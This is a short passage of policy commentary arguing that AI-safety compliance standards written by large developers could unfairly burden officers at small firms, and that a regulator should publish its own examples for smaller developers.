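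The standards are a bigger danger to small firms than the paperwork. If the largest developers help write the guidance on reasonable steps, they will describe what they already do, and an officer at a smaller company could be liable for lacking a monitoring system that only the largest can afford. The British test can in principle account for differences between firms, because what is reasonable depends on the job. An AI regulator would also have to publish examples for smaller developers, and the large companies should not draft them.
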